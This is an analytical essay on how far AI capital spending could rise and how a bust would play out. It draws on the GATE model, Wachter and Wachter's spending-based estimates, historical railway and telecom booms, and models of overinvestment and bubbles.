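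They traced the problem to two assumptions. The first, which they consider arbitrary, is the curve that converts compute into automated tasks. GATE's curve starts with 10% of tasks automated, stays flat until AI systems are trained with a certain amount of compute, then climbs steadily to 100%. The paper supports the 10% with the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s and with a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017. It acknowledges that the evidence for where the climb begins is weak.

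Their second objection concerns how tasks combine. GATE uses one number for how easily any task can stand in for any other, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as interchangeable as any other pair. This number determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy. Suppose that AI does a third of the work in unlimited quantities and people do the rest as before. At GATE's default setting of −0.65, the effective supply of labor rises by a factor of about 1.9, because

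(2/3)^(1/−0.65) ≈ 1.87

It rises by only 8% at −5, the lowest value Epoch AI allows. The true value probably varies by industry. Potlogea and Ho say that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years, but that result still depends on the assumed automation curve.

Uncertainty about AI's future also affects how much the model invests. Potlogea and Ho got first-year investment down to about 15% of world output when they added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Their other change, weaker rewards for research, had little effect, possibly because it reduces the payoff from better chips and software but not from buying more chips.

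A 15% share is still about 40 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors invest so much less. Governments might restrict AI or tax away unusually high profits. Automating physical work will require robots, whose cost nobody knows yet. Investors may also dislike gambles whose odds they can't estimate, expect life to go on as normal, or copy one another. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

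Some of these explanations are easier to test than others. Fear of future taxes, for instance, should affect Amazon as much as a small startup, while reluctance to stand out should fade as more companies spend heavily. Hyperscalers' spending has doubled since 2025, which fits the idea that investors are becoming less cautious. But it would have to grow many times over to support GATE's numbers.

The published reviews suggest changes that would move GATE's predictions in opposite directions. The review that recommends a better account of adjustment costs also recommends adding taxes and subsidies, and notes that companies racing for monopoly profits may invest too much. A single-planner model omits that race, so a more realistic market would not necessarily lower the predicted spending. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, argues that GATE is too slow. He objects that it effectively ignores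 superhuman AI and does not settle whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories. Even the model's fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much less aggressive than the outcome he considers most likely.

Greenblatt's point about factories applies to any limit based on history. Human engineers and crews built the railways, and a boom in which machines do much of the building might not have the same limits. But the companies are still waiting for suppliers, as Microsoft's delayed capacity shows, so Greenblatt's point is a stronger reason to doubt the limits in later years than in the next two or three.

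Epoch AI's documentation says that GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not the group's forecasts. The model's figure of 24% of world output is therefore not a prediction of what companies will spend.

### Working backward from actual spending

Wachter and Wachter avoid the problem of valuing compute by starting from what companies spend. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity, *z*, and its capital, *K*:

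output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return, which together come to 40 cents a year. This rule keeps a company's capital in proportion to its productivity.

This makes it possible to read productivity off the spending figures. The hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022, which at 25% depreciation would maintain a stock of $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity then rose by an unknown factor, *g*, and that companies expanded their stock to match in the first year and maintained it for the next three. Total spending over the four years would be

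620 × (0.25 + (*g* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*g*)

The first term is spending to replace what wore out of the old stock, the second is spending on the expansion, and the third is spending to maintain the larger stock. Actual and expected spending from 2024 through 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives *g* = 2.69. The required return doesn't affect this result, because it applies equally before and after the rise in productivity.

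The same calculation gives a factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. The wide range is a reason not to take 2.7 too literally, since competitors that buy similar chips should not differ so much in what the technology can do for them. Oracle started from very little AI capital, and it may be trying to win a larger share of the market, an effect the method can't separate from higher productivity.

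The 2.7 measures what managers believe, so it would be the same even if they were wrong. Wachter and Wachter's method therefore assumes that whatever companies are spending is justified. GATE has the opposite weakness as a way to set the limits of a forecast, because it can produce spending that no company would undertake.

### Why the standard brake gives the wrong shape

In the calculation above, all the new capital arrives in one year. To spread it out, Wachter and Wachter first considered the standard quadratic cost, the kind GATE uses for ordinary capital. They rejected it because it predicts that investment will slow down after a single jump in productivity, while actual AI investment has sped up.

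Spending is highest at the start, when the gap between the capital companies have and the capital they want is largest, and it falls as the gap closes. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that from 2029 on, companies close a third of the gap each year. This rule is simple, but it has the same flaw of putting the highest spending at the start. If the hyperscalers had followed it from the beginning, with $620 billion of compute and a target of 2.69 times that amount, their spending would have been very different from what it actually was.

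| Year | Spending if companies close a third of the gap each year ($ billion) | Actual or expected spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 504 | 226 |
| 2025 | 475 | 381 |
| 2026 | 456 | 755 |
| 2027 | 443 | 1,090 |

Investment also accelerated during earlier booms. British railway investment rose faster in 1846 than in 1845, and American telecom carriers increased their investment most in the last year of their boom. A model in which investment jumps and then fades would not have fit either boom.

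Booms may accelerate because projects take time to plan, as railway projects did while they waited for Parliament's approval. Investors may also raise their expectations several times instead of once. If so, each year's spending responds to a larger target, and the quadratic cost could still be right. A model with a single change in expectations can also produce an accelerating path if the cost applies to changes in investment instead of its level, so that going from $200 billion a year to $800 billion is expensive but staying at $800 billion is not. Spending should soon level off if companies are catching up with an old target, but it could keep rising if their targets do.

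Limiting how fast investment can grow makes a large difference in Wachter and Wachter's scenarios. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance that productivity in the AI sector will jump by another factor of 2.7 in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030. In all their scenarios, companies invest $1.7 trillion in 2028, about 5% of US GDP, in anticipation. If the 2029 jump happens, investment that year reaches $5.8 trillion, or 17% of GDP, without the limit, compared with about $2.4 trillion, or 7%, under the one-third rule. If productivity jumps again in 2030, investment under the rule would rise to about $3.9 trillion, or 11%.

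These shares are somewhat too high because they assume that GDP grows by 3% a year, without the extra growth that such jumps would bring. Even so, the rule limits the rise in 2029 to about two percentage points of GDP, almost exactly the average yearly rise in British railway investment. The rise of nearly four points in 2030 would be larger than railway investment's rise in any year. The one-third rule allows this because companies close a third of the gap however large it becomes.

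### How earlier AI forecasts used historical spending

Forecasters have previously used past spending, mostly on government projects, to cap their projections of AI investment. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy, and arrived at a median of 2052. That date depended partly on how much people would be willing to pay for a single training run, which Cotra assumed would be $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. If American GDP grew by 3% a year from its 2025 level, spending on one run would reach the ceiling around 2043.

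The Manhattan Project was one of the precedents for this ceiling. According to a summary of Cotra's report quoted on the wiki page *Manhattan Project*, the project's spending peaked at about 0.5% of American GDP, which makes a $100 billion training run in 2040 plausible.

The hyperscalers' capex passed 1% of US GDP in 2025, nearly two decades before spending on a single training run would reach that level on Cotra's path. This doesn't refute the ceiling, because capex pays for many training runs and for serving customers, and the equipment lasts for years. But it shows that a limit taken from government megaprojects can't be applied directly to an industry's total investment. Since 2024, capex has also grown faster each year than the 41% implied by Cotra's doubling every two years.

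GATE takes its central estimate of the compute needed to automate all work, 10^36.5 operations, from Cotra's report, but it has no equivalent of that report's spending ceiling. This helps explain why the two forecasts differ so much on investment despite using the same compute estimate.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might transform the economy, which GATE also draws on, ties the pace of investment to what AI can do. Spending accelerates after a "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, an acceleration that a quadratic cost does not produce. The path of investment is therefore sensitive to when investors notice AI's abilities, and spending on AI took off while economists still disagreed about whether it had raised productivity.

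Berg and Ho instead use the Manhattan Project and Apollo to set the size of a hypothetical government AI program. They calculate that if total compute investment reached a similar share of US GDP, the program could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. They treat that share as a scenario and leave open whether spending could go higher.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also drew on private booms. He projected $1 trillion a year of AI investment by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, and argued that this was possible partly because British investors had put about 40% of a year's GDP into railways during the 1840s. The projection looks good so far, since Wachter and Wachter now expect $1.09 trillion from the five hyperscalers alone in 2027. But a decade's total shows little about how fast investment rose. The average of 4% of GDP a year hides the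 rush of 1846 and the collapse after 1847.

### Years to 5%, 10% and 24% of US GDP

The ramp rate gives a more direct limit. If the investment share rises by a fixed number of points each year, then

years = (target share − current share) ÷ ramp rate

The table starts from hyperscaler spending of 2.5% of US GDP in 2026. It includes the average pace of AI spending since 2023 and the faster pace in 2026.

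| Pace | Points of GDP a year | Years to 5% | Years to 7.3%, the railway peak | Years to 10% | Years to 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telecom, 1996–2000 | 0.12 | 21 | 40 | 63 | 179 |
| AI, average for 2023–2026 | 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 31 |
| AI, 2026 alone | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| British railways, 1844–1847 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

With a ceiling at the railway peak of 7.3%, AI investment would never reach 10% or 24%. It would stop rising in 2028 or 2029 if it grew at the railway pace, and in about 2033 if it grew at AI's average pace. The ceiling doesn't change the 5% column. For the next year or two, then, a forecaster needs to estimate only the ramp rate and can leave the harder question of whether a ceiling is justified until later.

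The telecom row mainly shows that a historical limit can be too low. AI investment has already risen much faster than telecom investment did, so a model that limited it to telecom's pace would have been wrong every year since 2024. The railway row is a better upper limit, but it becomes less reliable in the columns further right. British railway investment rose for only three years, by 6.3 points in total. Adding 6.3 points to AI's current share would bring it to 8.8% in 2029. Reaching 24% would take a decade at the railway pace, and no earlier boom sustained a similar pace for nearly that long.

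The starting point matters less. Starting from only AI-specific spending inside the United States, roughly 1.4% of GDP, would add half a year to every figure in the railway row and about a year and a half to the figures for AI's average pace.

Extrapolating percentage growth gives very different answers. The hyperscalers' share of GDP roughly doubled in 2026, and if it kept doubling each year, it would reach 10% in two years and 24% in a little over three. The same method would have failed for British railways. Railway investment's share of GDP grew by a factor of 2.2 in 1846, and two more years of such growth would have taken it to 24% in 1848, but by then the share was already falling.

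Investment in a technology can grow by a large percentage more easily when its share of GDP is small. Doubling a 1% share takes only another 1% of GDP, while doubling a 12% share takes another 12%, which has to come out of consumption or other investment. Percentage points of GDP measure that burden directly, so they are a better basis for a limit once the share is no longer tiny. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 already implies that the share will grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

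### The same calculation for world output

GATE's 24% is a share of world output, so it cannot be tested directly against any of the figures above. The hyperscalers' worldwide capex is about 0.7% of world output, and the United States produces about 27% of that output. Raising investment by one percentage point of American output therefore adds only 0.27 points to investment's share of world output.

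| Pace | Points of world output a year | Years to 5% | Years to 10% | Years to 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, average for 2023–2026 | 0.19 | 23 | 49 | 123 |
| AI, 2026 alone | 0.35 | 12 | 27 | 67 |
| Railway pace in the United States only | 0.57 | 8 | 16 | 41 |
| Railway pace in every country at once | 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

At telecom's pace, reaching even 5% of world output would take more than a century.

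The last two rows differ so much because they assume different numbers of countries take part. If the United States alone paid for the boom, 5% of world output would be about 19% of its GDP, far above the railway peak. If US spending were capped at 7.3% of GDP, the boom would reach only 2% of world output. If every country spent up to the same cap, the boom would reach 7.3% of world output, still below 10%.

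The last row is also the least realistic. It requires the whole world to build as fast as Britain did in its most extreme boom, and for much longer than Britain did if the target is 24%. A modeler could still use it as a generous limit in GATE by capping the rise in AI investment's share of world output at 2.1 points a year. A planner who wants to spend 24% immediately would then raise spending by the full amount allowed every year. Starting from 2026, spending would reach 10% of world output around 2030 and 24% in 2037.

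## What would a bust do to a modeled path of AI investment?

If the hyperscalers' spending fell after 2027 as steeply as British railway investment did after 1847, the value of their compute would shrink by about a quarter in five years. Their computing power would probably still grow, because a dollar buys more of it each year. A model like GATE can't produce such a bust by itself, since it assumes a planner who knows in advance what compute will earn.

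### Why perfect foresight rules out a bust

A planner with perfect foresight never builds compute that it later regrets, but its spending can still fall sharply. In the simplest version of Wachter and Wachter's model, companies spend about $1.2 trillion in one year to expand their stock 2.7-fold, then about $420 billion a year to maintain it. The companies plan this 65% drop in advance, and every dollar they invest earns the return they expected.

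A real bust can push spending below the cost of replacing worn-out assets, as happened to American railroads after 1893 and to electric utilities in the 1930s. Owners let their assets run down when they have more than they can use or can't raise money. A planner who foresaw this would have built less.

The planner model also has no recessions. Whatever the planner stops spending on compute goes straight into consumption or other investment, so nobody loses a job in between. The Bank for International Settlements warned in 2026 that earlier technology booms had ended in economy-wide recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Those recessions varied a lot in size, and the one after the telecom boom was mild.

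To produce a bust, a modeler has to remove one of the planner's advantages. The modeler can make investors unsure what AI will earn, replace the single planner with several competing companies, or let share prices rise above the value of future profits.

### Investors learn that returns are lower

Suppose companies have built $1,669 billion of compute, the amount that a 2.7-fold rise in productivity justifies in Wachter and Wachter's model, and then learn that the true rise was only twofold. The stock they want falls in proportion, to about $1,240 billion. A productivity shortfall of about a quarter is therefore enough to stop spending completely, but only for about a year, because compute depreciates at 25% a year. Railroad track depreciates at 1.54% a year, so a railroad that needed to shrink its track by the same proportion would have to stop spending for 19 years.

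Nobody can predict when such a bust will start. If investors could see the bad news coming, they would already have cut back.

In the best-known learning model, by contrast, the technology succeeds. In Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), people try a new technology on a small scale and revise their estimate of its productivity as results come in. Good results raise share prices at first, but prices fall later as wide adoption spreads the technology's risks to the whole economy. Campbell and Turner tested this theory on British railways and found little support for it. The model predicts that prices reach bottom when adoption becomes certain, which Pástor and Veronesi date to 2002 for the internet and around 1857 for American railroads. The rise and fall should be largest for technologies that, like AI, are very uncertain and spread quickly.

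Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code. They found that, with its standard settings, prices fall only under the artificial assumption that the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, risk builds gradually and share prices keep rising.

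The dot-com crash is another test of the theory, which requires share prices to fall while expected profits are still rising. During the crash, the profitability of Nasdaq companies was falling steeply. This favors the simpler explanation that investors learned returns were lower than they had hoped.

Both of these papers are about share prices. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) connects prices to investment. In its model, overoptimistic investors bid up the value of AI capital, and companies respond by installing more of it. As AI does more work, income shifts toward the owners of capital, who save more of it, which lowers interest rates. Once enough capital is installed, low interest rates make it worth keeping even after the optimism has gone. If investors realize they were too optimistic before that much is installed, the economy slides back to where it started.

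The timing of the correction therefore determines whether the boom has a lasting effect. A lasting effect is harder to achieve with chips than with railroad track, because capital has to earn enough to cover interest and depreciation, and chips depreciate faster. Caballero's numbers are only illustrative, and they don't show how close the present boom is to that threshold.

### Rivals build for the same customers

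Companies can also build too much when they all understand the technology, because a company that holds back only loses customers to the others. Suppose a market can support $1 trillion of compute, and each of five companies builds enough to serve 30% of it. Together they own $1.5 trillion of compute. Wachter and Wachter describe this winner-take-all race, which comes from a 1980 model by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

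*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, applies this idea to AI using company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. Returning to the efficient level would require cutting spending by a third in the first case and by two-thirds in the second. Companies would have to cut further for a while to work off the surplus they had already built.

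In the BIS model, disappointing revenue triggers the bust. Overbuilding alone doesn't, since rivals can keep it up for as long as money is available. Debt and the rush to commit money early both make a bust more likely, and because companies own stakes in one another, one failure can spread. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and the specialized nature of AI hardware adds to the damage. A company that can't pay its lenders has to sell chips to other AI companies, which are probably short of money too, so the chips sell for little and the lenders lose more.

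This explanation fits the telecom boom well, when one city had twenty carriers. It also implies that the AI companies with the most debt will cut spending first, which can be tested. The factor of 1.5 is much less certain because it depends on how much customers would increase their AI purchases if prices fell, and there is little evidence on that yet.

### Prices rise above fundamentals

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) splits a share price into two parts. The fundamental value is what the company's future profits are worth today. The bubble is the rest, which buyers pay only because they expect to resell the share.

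Rational investors wouldn't buy into a bubble if they knew when it would end. Nobody would buy on the last day, so nobody would buy the day before, and so on back to the present. For rational investors to buy, the end date has to be uncertain. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026; first circulated in 2025) describes an economy in which investors know that a crash will come but not when, and a bubble is still the only possible outcome.

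In the simplest version of the model, young people save a fixed fraction of their income by buying stocks, so stock prices grow with income instead of dividends. If income grows by 5% a year and dividends by 2%, the ratio of prices to dividends rises to about 1.8 times its starting level in 20 years. The ratio keeps rising while the new technology raises productivity faster in some kinds of work than in others. Each year there is some chance that the technology matures, which ends both this difference and the bubble.

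The yearly chance of a crash determines how long the bubble is likely to last, but not whether it exists. If that chance is 10%, the bubble lasts ten years on average. The longer it lasts, the further prices move from dividends. In the meantime, new companies can sell shares at high prices and hire more researchers, whose discoveries remain useful after the crash.

I would not be right to treat this as the most likely explanation of a bust.

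The result for an economy with research companies requires a risk aversion below 1, which is lower than economists usually assume. Wachter and Wachter use 3 in their main example, and Pástor and Veronesi use 4. The link to data centers is also weak, because the hyperscalers have paid for most of theirs out of profits. A crash in share prices would do far more harm to companies that depend on new investors. Wang and Chen see the most bubble-like prices among private AI developers, thinly profitable software companies and speculative data center projects.

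Growth modelers should still be wary of the common assumption that everything eventually grows at the same rate. In the model of Hirano and colleagues, that assumption alone makes a bubble impossible.

### A steep fall without a mistake

Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario already includes a fall of historic size. In 2028, companies raise their stock of compute to $2,966 billion in case AI productivity jumps again. The jump doesn't come in 2029 or 2030, an outcome with a 25% probability. Companies then want only $1,763 billion of compute, which costs $441 billion a year to maintain.

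That is 60% below the estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, a slightly deeper fall than the 52% in telecom. It is 74% below the scenario's peak of $1,715 billion in 2028, almost the same fall as for American railroads after 1871. Spending would be about 1.2% of US GDP in 2031, roughly its share in 2025.

In this scenario, the first 2.7-fold rise in productivity was real and adds about 5% to GDP. Spending still falls, because companies had been expanding for a further advance that didn't happen.

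Spending would fall below $441 billion before settling there. Companies enter 2030 with $2,966 billion of compute, and a year's depreciation reduces that only to about $2,225 billion. The formula, taken literally, has them sell $460 billion of it. If nobody wants used chips, companies would instead buy no compute in 2030 and about $95 billion worth in 2031, before rising to $441 billion. Under Wachter and Wachter's rule that companies close a third of the gap between the compute they have and the compute they want each year, spending would bottom out at about $340 billion in 2030 and then recover slowly.

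Getting back to the 2027 level would take another jump in productivity. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of one at 4% a year after 2030, which implies a 44% chance that none arrives within 20 years. American railroads took 10 to 16 years to regain their peaks, and telecom carriers still haven't regained theirs.

### What happens to chips when spending stops

If companies stopped buying compute altogether, the time until their stock lost half its value would be

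years = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − δ)

At 25% annual depreciation, chips lose half their value in 2.4 years. Whole data centers take 4.3 years at a 15% rate, and railroads take 45 years at Ulmer's rate. After five years without spending, the chips would keep 24% of their value and the railroad 93%. Fiber also stayed usable for decades. If an AI company went bankrupt, its buildings and power connections would hold their value longest for a buyer.

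However, a chip can lose value without losing computing power. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, an old chip loses 23% of its value a year because new ones are better. If the total loss is 25% a year, breakage accounts for a loss of about 2.5% of computing power a year, since 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975. After a five-year halt, 88% of the computing power would still be running. GATE assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year, which would leave 17%.

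The table shows how several falls in investment would affect the roughly $2.2 trillion of compute that the hyperscalers will own at the end of 2027. The telecom row copies the pattern of yearly cuts after 2000, with the fifth year set equal to the fourth, and the railway row copies the pattern after 1847. Every row assumes that compute loses 25% of its value each year. The last column gives a range because the share of chips that physically fail each year could be anywhere from 25% to 2.5%. It also assumes that a dollar keeps buying 30% more computing each year.

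| Spending after 2027 | Spending in fifth year ($ billion) | Value of compute after five years ($ billion) | Change in value | Computing power (2027 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1,090 billion | 1,090 | 3,850 | +75% | 5.3–6.5 |
| Falls like telecom | 530 | 2,350 | +7% | 2.9–4.0 |
| Drops at once to $441 billion | 441 | 1,870 | −15% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Falls like British railways | 240 | 1,650 | −25% | 1.7–2.8 |
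| Stops completely | 0 | 520 | −76% | 0.2–0.9 |

A telecom-sized fall would hardly shrink the stock. In 2027 the companies will be spending about twice what they need for replacement, so halving that would still leave enough to maintain what they have. A railway-sized fall would take spending well below replacement, and the stock would keep shrinking after the fifth year, toward about $960 billion.

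The depreciation rate matters as much as the size of the fall. At a 15% rate, the stock would be worth almost the same after five years, even with the railway-sized fall. Progress in chips also matters, and designers might slow down if their customers stopped buying. If chips stopped improving in 2027 and a quarter of them failed each year, the railway-sized fall would leave about 12% less computing power than at the start.

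### Would AI progress slow as much as spending?

AI progress would probably slow less than spending, because much of that progress comes from better methods. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations in training, although a reply there notes that the largest ones may have used more.

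A training run of that size needs little of the industry's hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days. At $40,000 each, they would cost $1.2 billion, about 0.05% of the compute that the hyperscalers will own at the end of 2027. Even after five years without any spending, companies would have enough chips for hundreds of such runs at once, if they could spare them from serving customers.

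Recent results from OpenAI also suggest that hardware isn't the whole explanation. The company published how well 13 of its models, after pretraining alone, predict unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Hardware spending was growing quickly both before and after that month, so it probably didn't cause such a sudden change, though a much larger training run could have contributed.

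Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains from better data and better designs by training small models with the public data and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

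In 2027 the hyperscalers' computing power should nearly double, and with a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency, useful computing would grow about 3.6-fold. After a railway-sized fall in spending of 78%, computing power would grow by only 11% to 23% a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, useful computing would still grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year. By this rough estimate, the number of doublings per year would fall by around 40%.

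Efficiency might not keep improving at the same rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026) also explains, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, that some improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. A new design might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a large one, so companies that stopped making their runs larger would miss some of the gain. Davidson expects this effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

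Another part of recent progress comes from letting models use more computing on each task after training. Tillman notes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that some models now keep improving as they are given more computing per task, well beyond the amount they used in training. A company with fewer chips could still do this for a few difficult problems, but not for millions of customers at once.

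Better algorithms could also deepen the bust. In the late 1990s, each improvement in multiplexing let the same fiber carry more traffic, which added to the glut. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for a task would likewise add to a glut of chips, unless customers respond to the lower price by using at least twice as much AI.
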